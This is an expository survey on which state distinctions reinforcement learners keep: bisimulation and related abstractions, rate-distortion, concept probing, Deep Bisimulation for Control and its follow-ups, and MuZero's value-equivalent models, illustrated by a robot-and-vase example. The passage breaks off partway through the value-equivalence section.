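# Which distinctions a bounded learner keeps, and whether they match human concepts

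## What it means to keep or drop a distinction

A state abstraction is a mapping that groups the possible situations in a decision problem and treats each group as a single situation. Every learner with limited memory, experience or computing time relies on such a mapping, even if no one designed it. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car in a busy city. To drive well, the car needs to track the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the traffic lights and the pedestrians, but not the colour of the buildings or the kind of trees along the road. A car whose internal state leaves out the trees has less to learn, and more of what it learns will carry over to another city.

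Most of the exact results on which distinctions a learner can drop without loss come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Information theory describes what to drop when some loss is unavoidable, and psychologists have studied how people plan and categorise while keeping only part of a scene in mind. The formal theories do not by themselves settle whether the surviving distinctions match the ones people make. People sort the world by concepts such as "the vase is broken" or "the king is in check", and they often care about these for reasons that no reward signal reflects, so a learner can do its assigned job perfectly without needing them.

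### Decision problems and their values

The usual model of such a job is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state, which Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, write in essentially this form:

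$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Nobody computes that infinite sum term by term. The value of a state equals the reward now plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, and the Bellman operator turns this recurrence into a procedure. It takes any guess V at the value function and returns a better one:

$$(T^{\pi}V)(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

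If we replace the policy's average with the largest bracket over all actions, repeatedly applying the operator converges to the optimal value function V*, the best that any policy can achieve. Rosas (2026) proves in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* that each application multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most γ, so the process converges from any starting point. The bracket equals the action value Q*(s,a) if V is V*, and Q^π(s,a) if V is the value function of π.

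A learner can forget some details of a state because the formula uses only the state's rewards and the values of its successors. If both are the same for two states under every action, further updating will never give the states different values. Value equivalence, the criterion associated with the game-playing program MuZero, applies the same idea to whole models instead of single states.

### The robot and the vase

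A small example shows how the theories differ. A robot in room A must reach room B, and a vase in room A is either whole or broken. The robot has two actions. "Rush" always gets it to room B but breaks the vase. "Careful" gets it there with probability 0.5, otherwise leaves it in room A, and never breaks the vase. Reaching room B gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, the discount factor is 0.9, and breaking a whole vase carries a penalty of c.

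If the vase is already broken, the robot has no vase left to protect. Rushing gives a reward of 1 immediately, while trying the careful action first and rushing if it fails is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. The robot should therefore rush, and the optimal value is 1.

With a whole vase, rushing pays 1 − c. A robot that is careful until it arrives has a value that solves V = 0.5 + 0.45V, which gives about 0.909. The two options tie at c = 1/11, or about 0.091. So:

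- At c = 0 the robot should rush, and the value is 1.
- At c = 0.05 it should still rush, and the value is 0.95.
- At c = 0.5 it should be careful, and the value is about 0.909.

For c = 0.5, the Bellman operator converges quickly. From an initial guess of zero everywhere, successive updates raise the value of the whole-vase state to 0.5, 0.725 and 0.826, and it approaches 0.909.

The number c is what the reward function charges for the vase. It need not be what the vase is worth to its owner.

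### Five groupings, from fine to coarse

When may the robot stop keeping track of the vase? Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought earlier proposals into one ranked scheme of five groupings. The finest is bisimulation. Two states s and t belong together under it if, for every action a and every group C,

$$r(s,a)=r(t,a)\quad\text{and}\quad\Pr(s'\in C\mid s,a)=\Pr(s'\in C\mid t,a)$$

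This definition is circular, since it uses the groups it defines, but the circularity is harmless. It matters for the vase. When a careful robot fails to arrive, it stays in room A with the vase still whole or still broken, and those are different next states. At c = 0 the two starting states are still bisimilar, because their next states fall into the same group.

The other four groupings require members of a group to share less and less. For each grouping, the table lists what members must share and whether it merges the two vase states.

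| Grouping | What the members of a group share | c = 0 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | Rewards and chances of reaching each group, for every action | merges | separates | separates |
| Q^π | The value of every action, under every policy | merges | separates | separates |
| Q* | The value of every action, under optimal play | merges | separates | separates |
| a* | An optimal action and its value | merges | separates | separates |
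| π* | An optimal action | merges | merges | separates |

The Q^π row needs a qualification, because the policy can make action values depend on the vase even when the reward does not. Take c = 0 and a policy that is careful around whole vases and rushes past broken ones. Under that policy, the action "careful" is worth 0.909 with a whole vase and 0.95 with a broken one. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows a closely related result, that bisimulation preserves returns for policies defined over the merged states, which excludes policies that depend on the vase. With the same restriction, the Q^π grouping merges the vase states at c = 0.

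The first four rows come out the same only because the example is so small, and small changes can make them differ. For example, the owner of one house might charge 0.45 for a broken vase immediately, while the owner of another charges 0.5 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two charges have the same value, so the Q^π grouping merges the houses. Bisimulation separates them because their immediate rewards differ.

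Or give the robot a third action, a detour that always reaches room B and never touches the vase. Now the detour is optimal in both vase states and worth 1 in both, so the a* grouping merges them however large c is. The Q* grouping still separates them, since rushing remains worse with a whole vase. (Put a hallway in front of room A, where the only possible move is forward, and the Q* grouping merges the two hallway states as well. The Q^π grouping does not, because a policy that goes on to rush would pay for one vase and not for the other.)

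While the detour is open, a robot that uses the a* grouping behaves perfectly and never breaks a vase, but it has no internal record of whether the vase is whole. If somebody later blocks the detour, the robot has no basis for deciding to slow down.

*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates the main results on which groupings preserve an optimal policy. If a planner solves the smaller, grouped problem, its solution is optimal in the original problem for every grouping except π*. The results are a little weaker for Q-learning, a method that estimates action values from experience one step at a time. With bisimulation, Q^π and Q*, it converges and yields an optimal policy. With a*, it may not converge unless the learner's behaviour stays fixed, though the policy it yields is optimal either way. With π*, it can converge to a bad policy.

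π* merges states that share a best action even if the value of that action differs between them, and earlier decisions depend on that value. At c = 0.05 the robot should rush in both vase states, so π* merges them. Suppose two doors lead to room A. The vase is whole if the robot takes the first door and broken if it takes the second, which has a toll of 0.02. The second door is better, at 0.9 × 1 − 0.02 = 0.88 against 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. But a robot that has merged the two states treats both doors as leading to the same place, so it picks the first to avoid the toll.

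Walsh and colleagues show the same failure in a grid world with four state variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The Q* grouping keeps the colour and both coordinates, because the penalty for one action rises with the colour's value. The a* grouping drops the colour, because no optimal agent takes that action. The π* grouping keeps only one coordinate, and planning with it gives a policy that is suboptimal in the full problem.

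### When no lossless grouping is small enough

All five groupings demand exact agreement, and exact agreement is rare. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstractions offer nothing in environments where no two situations are quite alike. The obvious repair is a tolerance. If the Q* grouping accepts differences of up to 0.05 in action values, it merges the vase states at c = 0.05 and still separates them at c = 0.5. (Bisimulation metrics, which turn the yes-or-no relation into a distance between states, are a more refined repair.)

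A tolerance fixes how much error the learner accepts and lets the number of groups come out as it may. A learner with a fixed capacity has the opposite problem. It may be unable to afford even the coarsest lossless grouping, and then it has to decide which errors to make. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for lossy communication, describes that decision. Let Z be the label that the learner stores in place of the state S. The learner chooses the probabilities p(z|s) of storing each label so as to solve

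$$\min_{p(z\mid s)}\; I(S;Z)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(S,Z)\big]$$

The rate I(S;Z) is the number of bits the label carries about the state. The distortion d(S,Z) is the loss from acting on the label instead of the state. The factor β sets how many bits count as much as one unit of loss, so a larger β yields finer groupings.

In the vase example with c = 0.5, if the vase is whole half of the time, a robot that stores the vase's condition uses one bit and loses nothing. A robot that stores nothing must act the same way in both states. If it is always careful, it loses nothing when the vase is whole and 1/11 when it is broken, for an average loss of 1/22. If it always rushes, it loses about 0.2 on average, so its best policy is to always be careful. If the only options are to store the bit or store nothing, the bit is worth storing only when β exceeds 22.

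This forgetful robot spares every vase even though it cannot tell a whole one from a broken one. Careful behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a learner represents the thing it is being careful with. The robot's behaviour also depends on how common whole vases are. If fewer than 2 in 11 are whole, its best policy is to rush past all of them and break the few whole ones, because the loss from breakage, averaged over all the vases, is smaller than the loss from slowing down.

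Rosas measured how far lossy compression can go in three standard test problems: finding a way through four rooms, driving a taxi passenger to a destination, and fetching a key to open a door. The adaptive method Rosas used compresses actions as well as states. It starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it once the error left in solving the coarse problem is no bigger than the error due to the coarseness. It reached an optimal policy while retaining an effective 32%, 16% and 13% of the state-action pairs, whereas exact bisimulation achieved no compression in any of the three problems. Rosas attributes the gap to bisimulation keeping all the information about value, while the adaptive method allows errors in value that do not change what the agent should do. The problems are small enough to fit in a table, so the percentages are weak evidence about large networks. But bisimulation's failure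 to merge anything even in these problems is a fairly strong hint that real learners do not keep distinctions as fine as those bisimulation requires.

Dropping distinctions can also help a learner handle unfamiliar situations. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a version of the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves on an infinite grid towards a hidden goal, and after each step it learns only whether it got warmer or colder. It practises from starting points within three steps of the goal and then faces starting points much farther away. An agent that memorised what to do after each sequence of moves and signals would meet sequences it had never seen. An agent that sorts all such sequences into eight groups, one for each movement direction, can find the goal from any distance in near-optimal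 time. Mustakim and Lehnert prove a bound on the loss in the unfamiliar task and use it to show how a smaller set of groups can reduce that loss. They argue that a small, finite set is necessary because an agent gathers only finitely many experiences, while the possible histories are infinite. Their theorem and worked examples do not establish whether a trained network would find the eight groups unaided.

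### What counts as a human concept

The surviving groups need not have names. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) defines a human concept as one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. Having a concept involves being able to tell which things it applies to and being able to use it, as a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has not met before. Both abilities come in degrees. The stock of human concepts also changes over time, and "smartphone" was not among them a hundred years ago.

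The definition sets a low bar, which is useful here because it leaves open whether a learner keeps a given concept. "The vase is broken" is a human concept at both c = 0 and c = 0.5, and whether a learner keeps it is an empirical question. A learner may also rely on a distinction that people lack. Freiesleben's example is a fine texture typical of sweaters, which can help a network recognise them although nobody identifies a sweater that way.

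Which human concepts a learner needs depends on what it has to do. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) separates two demands on a world model, a learner's internal account of how states follow from earlier states and actions. Its internal state may need to be sufficient for predicting future observations or for choosing good actions, and meeting one demand doesn't guarantee meeting the other. At c = 0, a robot trained only on reward doesn't have to track the vase, but a robot trained to predict its next camera image does, because a whole vase and a heap of shards look different.

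### Decoded, used, generalised by

The claim that a network "has learned" the concept of a broken vase can refer to three different findings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

In the weakest sense, a network keeps a distinction if the concept can be decoded from its internal activations. To test for this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a named concept from those activations. They show the network many scenes, record the activations, label each scene "whole" or "broken", and check how well the probe predicts the label on new scenes. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The early layers of a robot's vision network carry most of the camera image, so a probe may well succeed there even at c = 0, where the vase is irrelevant to the robot's task.

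Decoding information from a learner's states is stronger evidence that the learner uses it when the learner had to store as little as possible. In one of Rosas's experiments, the task is to keep a ring of computers running while failures spread between neighbours. Rosas compressed this problem as far as near-optimal performance allowed and measured how much information the compressed states shared with features a person could name. On average, the states carried about 1.2 bits about the pattern of failures among neighbouring triples of machines and just under 1 bit about the number of failed machines. Because storage was so limited, the learner probably uses these bits. However, the named features overlap heavily, and the measurement cannot show which of them, if any, the states actually represent.

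Researchers have to intervene on a network to show that it uses a concept. According to Freiesleben, part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies, and removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Testing with concept activation vectors, a technique from 2018, partly meets this requirement. It fits a simple classifier to the network's activations to find the direction that separates examples of the concept from other images, then checks whether a shift along that direction changes the network's output. Its inventors found that one image classifier relied on red, among other colours, to recognise fire engines. However, the direction depends on the examples used. If basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction found for basketballs may instead correspond to the colour orange.

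Older work on image classifiers shows how much decoding and use can differ. In 2017 Bau and colleagues matched individual units to concepts by comparing where in an image a unit responded with where people had marked the concept. According to Freiesleben, they counted an overlap of 4% as a match, and one network had up to 37 units matched to "airplane". When members of the group later removed matched units, performance on the related class of images fell by about 8% on average, though it fell by half in one extreme case.

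If a robot has learned the optimal values, we can say exactly what should happen when an experimenter switches its internal record of the vase from "whole" to "broken". At c = 0.5 the robot changes from careful to rush. At c = 0.05 it rushes either way, but its value estimate rises from 0.95 to 1. At c = 0 nothing changes. An experimenter who watched only the robot's movements would wrongly conclude that the concept has no effect at c = 0.05, because the value estimate still depends on it. A claim that a learner uses a concept therefore has to specify which output the concept affects. Kim makes a related complaint about world models, and lists treating a successful probe as evidence of planning among the field's evaluation mistakes.

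The hardest finding to establish is that a network generalises by the concept, meaning that its behaviour still follows the concept in situations unlike those it was trained on. Freiesleben cites a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. On pictures like those in its training set, it appeared to distinguish the animals themselves. But engineers routinely reuse parts of trained networks for new tasks with good results, which would not work if the networks had learned only accidental features of their first data set.

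A robot can pass the tests for decoding and use but still fail here. Suppose that in training every whole vase stood on a table and every broken one lay on the floor. A probe for "the vase is whole" will do well on these scenes, and intervening along its direction will switch the robot between careful and rush. Both results are equally consistent with a robot that tracks whether anything is standing on the table. Telling the two possibilities apart requires a scene absent from training, such as a whole vase on the floor.

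## Robot controllers trained to ignore distracting backgrounds

Experimenters can most easily find out which distinctions a learner has dropped when they know beforehand which ones do not matter. In a robot simulator, they can replace the plain wall behind a walking robot with a film of street traffic and leave the physics and the reward unchanged. A controller that works from camera images then receives very different pictures of what is, for walking, the same situation. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained controllers for this setting with Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). The method bases its standard of sameness on bisimulation, the finest of the five groupings above.

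### From a yes-or-no grouping to a distance

Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig brought bisimulation to MDPs in 2003. Their definition is brittle because it merges states only if their rewards and their chances of reaching each group are exactly equal. It merges the vase states at c = 0 but separates them at c = 0.000001, just as it does at c = 0.5. Even with no penalty for breakage, the states would separate if shards on the floor lowered the careful action's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4999. A learner that estimates rewards and probabilities from experience will almost never get two estimates that agree exactly, so in practice it would merge nothing.

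In 2004 Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup replaced the relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, give it as the only distance d that satisfies

$$d(s,t)=\max_{a}\Big[\,|r(s,a)-r(t,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second compares where the action leads, using the Wasserstein distance W_d between probability distributions over next states. We can picture the first distribution as heaps of earth lying on the possible next states, and the second as the heaps we want. Moving earth from one state to another takes work equal to the amount moved times the distance d between the states, and W_d is the least total work needed to turn the first arrangement into the second. If the two distributions put their weight on states that are close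 together, W_d is small even if no state appears in both. This matters for cameras, which almost never produce the same image twice.

W_d depends on the distance it helps define, so the distance has to be computed by repeated updates, as values are, starting from zero for every pair of states. The final distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

### The bound on values

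Ferns and colleagues showed that the optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them:

$$|V^*(s)-V^*(t)|\le d(s,t)$$

The proof follows the Bellman operator one update at a time. Begin with the guess V₀ = 0 everywhere, for which the inequality holds because distances are never negative. Now suppose it holds for the guess Vₙ. The next guess in each state is the largest, over all actions, of the reward plus the discounted expected value of Vₙ. Two such maxima cannot differ by more than the largest difference for any single action, so

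$$|V_{n+1}(s)-V_{n+1}(t)|\le\max_a\Big[\,|r(s,a)-r(t,a)|+\gamma\,\big|\mathbb{E}V_n(s')-\mathbb{E}V_n(t')\big|\Big]$$

For action a, the earth-moving plan with the smallest average distance pairs each bit of probability on a successor of s with an equal bit on a successor of t. By assumption, the values in each pair differ by at most the distance between the two successors, so the expected values differ by at most the plan's average distance, which is W_d. Substituting W_d turns the right-hand side into d(s,t). Therefore, if the inequality holds for one guess, it holds for the next, and in the limit it holds for V*.

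The bound can be loose, as the vase states show at c = 0.5. Rushing pays 0.5 with a whole vase and 1 with a broken one, and it ends the task either way, so this action contributes 0.5. The careful action pays 0.5 on average in both states. Half of the time it ends the task, and otherwise the robot stays where it was. The cheapest plan matches the two endings at no cost and moves the remaining half from "whole" to "broken", at a cost of 0.5d. The distance must therefore satisfy

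$$d=\max(0.5,\;0.9\times0.5\,d)=0.5$$

The optimal values, 0.909 and 1, differ by about 0.091. The metric puts the states more than five times as far apart as their values require, because it takes the maximum over every action, including rushing past a whole vase, which an optimal robot never does. As c rises further, the distance also rises, but the gap in value stays at 1/11.

In the version with a detour, both vase states have the same optimal value, but the distance between them is still 0.5. This surplus is useful because a robot whose internal states preserved that distance would still have a record of the vase if somebody blocked the detour.

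### Following a single policy

The metric is hard to use at scale. When an action is a set of continuous motor forces, nobody can take the maximum over all of them, and according to Castro and colleagues the cost of exact computation grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states. In 2020 Pablo Samuel Castro dropped the maximum and compared states only under a given policy π:

$$d^{\pi}(s,t)=|r^{\pi}(s)-r^{\pi}(t)|+\gamma\,W_{d^{\pi}}\big(P^{\pi}(\cdot\mid s),\,P^{\pi}(\cdot\mid t)\big)$$

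Here r^π and P^π are the rewards and transitions averaged over the policy's actions. This on-policy distance bounds the difference in V^π, which the original metric does not always do. At c = 0 the original metric puts the vase states at distance zero, although their values can differ under a policy that reacts to the vase.

With this change, the distinctions a learner keeps depend on how it behaves. With c = 0.5 again, a robot that is always careful collects the same rewards in both states, so the on-policy distance is 0. If it always rushes, the distance is 0.5. For the optimal robot, which is careful only around whole vases, the distance is about 0.909, because the formula now compares the reward for a careful step with the reward for a rush. Training an encoder on the always-careful robot's behaviour would therefore not encourage it to keep the vase's condition, which the robot needs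 to know in order to learn that it can rush past broken vases.

MICo simplifies the computation further. It draws one next state from each distribution independently and averages the distances between the draws, instead of searching for the pairing with the smallest average distance. A learner can estimate this average from raw experience. Because the draws are independent, a state can be at a positive distance from itself. For the always-careful robot, two draws from the same state often differ in whether the robot has arrived, so a whole-vase state is about 0.53 from itself, exactly as far as it is from the broken-vase state. Even so, when Castro and colleagues added MICo to the training of several existing agents, it raised their scores on Atari games, and it also improved DBC on simulated robots.

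### How Deep Bisimulation for Control trains an encoder

An encoder is a network that turns an observation into a short list of numbers, its code. In DBC the observation is a stack of recent camera frames and the code has 50 numbers. The aim is that the distance between two codes should equal the on-policy bisimulation distance between the situations behind them. Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts, and the program stores each observation, action, reward and next observation.
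2. The program draws a batch of stored experiences and pairs each one with another at random.
3. For each pair it computes a target, which is the gap between the two rewards plus the discounted Wasserstein distance between the predicted next codes.
4. It adjusts the encoder to bring the distance between the two current codes closer to the target.

In symbols, with z for a code and P̂ for the learned model that predicts the next code, the encoder minimises

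$$J=\Big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid z_i,a_i),\,\hat P(\cdot\mid z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for bell curves, and P̂'s predictions are bell curves. Meanwhile, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, learns a policy from the codes, and its value estimates also adjust the encoder. The training does not reward the encoder for reproducing the image.

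### Videos, traffic and what the encoder kept

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated robots that includes a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. They ran each task with three backgrounds: the plain original, coloured circles drifting like gas molecules, and natural videos. SLAC, which learns its codes by reconstructing the images, generally did best on the plain background. With the circles, DBC's performance held steady while the other methods' performance began to fall, and with the videos DBC did substantially better than the rest. The theory predicts this pattern, because a code that can reconstruct the whole image has to include the background video.

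In one further test, a controller trained with circles in the background also worked with videos in the background. In another, an encoder trained on walking and then frozen was good enough for new controllers to learn standing and running. Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact bisimulation code keeps everything that influences current or future reward, so it also works for any new reward that depends only on those factors. They expect the walking encoder to fail at picking up objects, because objects don't affect the reward for walking.

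They also built a driving task in CARLA, a realistic traffic simulator. The car had to drive as far as it could along a highway in 1,000 time steps, among 20 other vehicles, using five roof cameras. The reward was forward progress minus penalties for the impulse of any collision and for steering. The table gives averages over 100 episodes for DBC, for SAC working directly from the images, and for DeepMDP, a method that trains the encoder to predict the reward and its own next code.

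| After 100,000 training steps | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes (100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Average distance | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |

DBC drove farthest, but DeepMDP had milder crashes. Even DBC succeeded in only about a quarter of its episodes. Each method had only three training runs, so the ranking is suggestive at most.

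To see what the encoder had kept, Zhang and colleagues plotted its codes in two dimensions with t-SNE, an algorithm that tries to keep similar codes close together. In the robot tasks, neighbouring points came from images of the robot in almost the same pose against unrelated backgrounds. When they averaged ten neighbouring images, the robot stayed crisp and the background blurred. In the driving task, one neighbourhood contained scenes with an obstacle on the right, which could be a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. In another, the car had flipped onto its left side, beside walls that the setting sun had coloured differently. A third contained scenes of open road under various skies.

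Some of these neighbourhoods match human concepts rather well, such as "the car has flipped over". Others group things that people readily distinguish, such as walls and trucks, because the reward penalises the impulse of a crash but has no term for what or whom the car hits. Trucks, unlike walls, can drive off, so exact bisimulation would separate the two wherever that affects later rewards. The pictures are weak evidence, though, because the examples are few and hand-picked, t-SNE distorts distances, and a probe can sometimes distinguish two codes that lie close together.

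### Collapse, explosion and the repairs

The on-policy distance depends entirely on differences in reward, which may be absent early in training. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) proves that the distance between any two states is at most the largest difference in r^π divided by 1 − γ. Suppose a robot earns a reward only in a distant room that it has not yet found. Every reward so far is zero, so the correct on-policy distance between any two states is also zero, and the encoder learns to give every image the same code. A controller that receives the same code everywhere is unlikely to find the room. The original metric avoids this problem because its maximum includes the actions that lead to the room.

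The opposite failure, in which the distances between codes explode, comes from the learned model P̂. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no true distance exceeds 100. But the model can predict next codes that are farther apart than any real ones. The training target then grows, the encoder spreads its codes to match, and the next predictions are even farther apart. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong observed this when they trained DBC to balance a pole on a cart and rewarded it only when the pole was almost exactly upright.

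The repaired method caps the size of the codes, which stopped the explosion. To counter collapse, it adds a curiosity bonus, which rewards the robot for reaching situations that its model predicts badly, and an inverse-dynamics objective, which trains the encoder so that another network can infer the robot's action from two successive codes. On the pole task, plain SAC also succeeded, but it failed once random numbers were appended to its observations. The version with the cap and the curiosity bonus still balanced the pole with those numbers added. In a harder test, with sparse rewards and a video background, DBC made no progress, while the repaired method learned the task.

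The inverse-dynamics objective stabilises training and also changes which distinctions are worth keeping. Exact bisimulation merges the two vase states at c = 0. But if the camera shows a whole vase before a step and shards after it, the action must have been "rush". Having to infer its own actions therefore gives a robot a reason to keep track of the vase, even though the reward gives it none.

The on-policy formula also has subtler faults. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe two states in which a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. One action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, but which action earns the 1 differs between the states. The average rewards are equal and the formula gives a distance of zero, so a controller that merges the states has no basis for choosing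 the better action. They propose comparing rewards for each pair of actions and then averaging the differences. They also object to the fixed balance between the reward term and the future term, and replace it with a weight that the learner adjusts during training.

They added both changes to MICo and to SimSR, a related method that measures the angle between codes, and tested them on nine robot tasks. The original versions each scored below DrQ-v2, the same learner without a metric, on seven of the nine. The revised MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight tasks and the revised SimSR on all nine. On one difficult reaching task, SimSR's score rose from 95 to 857. The backgrounds were plain, however, so these results measure how well the methods learn to control a robot, not whether the revised distances filter out distractions better.

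*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent fix for sparse rewards, uses predicted rewards instead of observed ones when calculating the distance between situations. It trains a network to predict the total reward over the next several steps as a bell curve, then compares random draws from these curves. Because the draws vary, the expected distance stays above zero even where the robot has never received a reward. The method also gives the robot a bonus for moving towards situations far from the average one. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, its best success rates were 87.9% at pulling an object with a stick and 98.4% at pushing an object back, both higher than those of every other method tested.

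Their proof explains less than these scores suggest. Random draws create distance between any two states, even those with no important difference, so a positive distance need not be informative. The gain may come mainly from predicting several steps ahead, which produces different predictions for states near a reward and states far from it. Predicted rewards worked better than observed ones on most of the tasks Liang and colleagues compared, but that comparison changed both the look-ahead and the randomness at once.

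### Does the metric do the work?

All of these methods train the encoder on several objectives at once, so a good score does not show that the metric was responsible. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared five metric-based methods with two that use no metric, SAC and DeepMDP, on 370 combinations of 34 robot tasks and many kinds of distraction. SimSR scored highest on most tasks where the controller received numerical measurements, and RAP, another metric-based method, scored highest on most tasks with camera images. DBC consistently did worst, while SAC and DeepMDP did well. Greyscale videos, the usual test since DBC, were hardly more difficult than plain backgrounds, and random noise in every background pixel was the hardest setting.

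They also measured the filtering directly with their denoising factor, which compares two average distances between codes: Pos, for observations that differ only in the distraction, and Neg, for observations drawn at random.

$$\text{denoising factor}=\frac{\text{Neg}-\text{Pos}}{\text{Neg}+\text{Pos}}$$

To isolate the metric's effect, Luo and colleagues trained a separate encoder on the metric objective alone while an ordinary SAC agent gathered the experience. This encoder filtered out some noise, but less than one trained only to predict its own next code. Adding the metric to that prediction objective generally did not help. Layer normalisation, a routine rescaling of the codes, often mattered more. It raised DeepMDP's score on a hard finger-turning task from 168 to 926 out of 1,000, while DBC stayed below 100.

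Part of the explanation is theoretical. Luo and colleagues prove that the original metric assigns distance zero to observations that differ only in a distraction. The on-policy version is guaranteed to do so only if the policy ignores the distraction. In the vase example, the vase's condition doesn't affect the reward when c = 0, but if the robot is careful around whole vases and rushes past broken ones, the on-policy distance between the two states is still 0.909. Similarly, if a half-trained controller reacts to the film behind it, the on-policy metric can separate observations that differ only in the film.

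This retest covers far more tasks than the 2020 experiments and separates causes that they did not, so it should count for more. It is evidence against distance-matching as a training method, but not against bisimulation as an account of what to keep. DeepMDP's two objectives, predicting the reward and predicting the next code, turn the two conditions in Givan, Dean and Greig's definition of bisimulation into prediction tasks. SimSR's success on noisy measurements also relied on predicting its own next code, and DeepMDP with layer normalisation performed about as well as SimSR on six such tasks.

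### Irrelevant to the reward

The theory thus predicts fairly well which details a controller can drop when the designers already know what is irrelevant, as they do in the background tests, where they added the distractions themselves. Luo and colleagues formally assume that each situation splits into a task-relevant part and a distraction. They also assume that the distraction, like clouds or a film, never affects the reward and changes over time without any influence from the robot's actions.

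The vase does not, even at c = 0, because the robot can break it. Bisimulation still merges the whole and the broken vase, because it keeps only differences that ever affect the reward. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding information this way could lead to unsafe decisions in situations that training did not cover. Success with video backgrounds is little evidence against this risk, because a robot cannot damage a video playing behind it.

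## MuZero and models that predict only value

Bisimulation defines which situations a learner may merge. A learner that plans ahead also needs a model of the world. In DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, this model only has to predict rewards, values and good moves.

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained MuZero without giving it the rules of any game. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules, at chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where 100% is the level of a human tester, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier program.

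### Three networks and one loss

MuZero has three networks. The representation network h turns the observations so far into a code z. The dynamics network g takes a code and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next code. The prediction network f takes a code and returns an estimate of its value and a policy prior, which gives a probability for each action.

$$z^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad(\hat r^{k},z^{k})=g(z^{k-1},a^{k}),\qquad(\hat p^{k},\hat v^{k})=f(z^{k})$$

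To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search, which tries out sequences of actions inside the model. At each step, the search favors actions for which the sum of the estimated value so far and a bonus is high. The bonus is proportional to the prior and shrinks each time the search visits the action, so the search rarely tries actions with a low prior probability. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero picks its move according to how often the search visited each one.

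Training repeats these steps:

1. The program plays, and stores the observations, actions, rewards and search results.
2. It picks a stored moment, and the representation network encodes it.
3. The dynamics network advances the code five times, using the actions that the program really took.
4. At the starting code and after each advance, the program compares the predictions with their targets. The target for the reward is the reward that followed. The target for the value is the final result in a board game. In an Atari game, it is the sum of the next n rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after them. The target for the policy is the share of visits that the search gave to each action.
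5. It adjusts all three networks together to reduce the total error.

Leaving aside a small penalty on large network weights, the loss is

$$\ell_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{r}(r_{t+k},\hat r^{k})+\ell^{v}(G_{t+k},\hat v^{k})+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},\hat p^{k})\Big]$$

where K is 5, G is the value target and π the search's policy. None of these targets refers to the picture on the screen or the position of the pieces. The codes don't have to contain enough information to redraw the board, and the code that g predicts for the next move doesn't have to match the code that h would produce once the move had been made.

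### When two models are equally good for planning

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a general account of why such a model can be enough. A planner of this kind uses a model only to compute Bellman updates. If two models give the same updates for every policy and every function that the planner will ever use, it makes no difference which of them the planner has. With Π for the chosen set of policies, 𝒱 for the chosen set of functions and a tilde for the learned model, value equivalence to the real environment means

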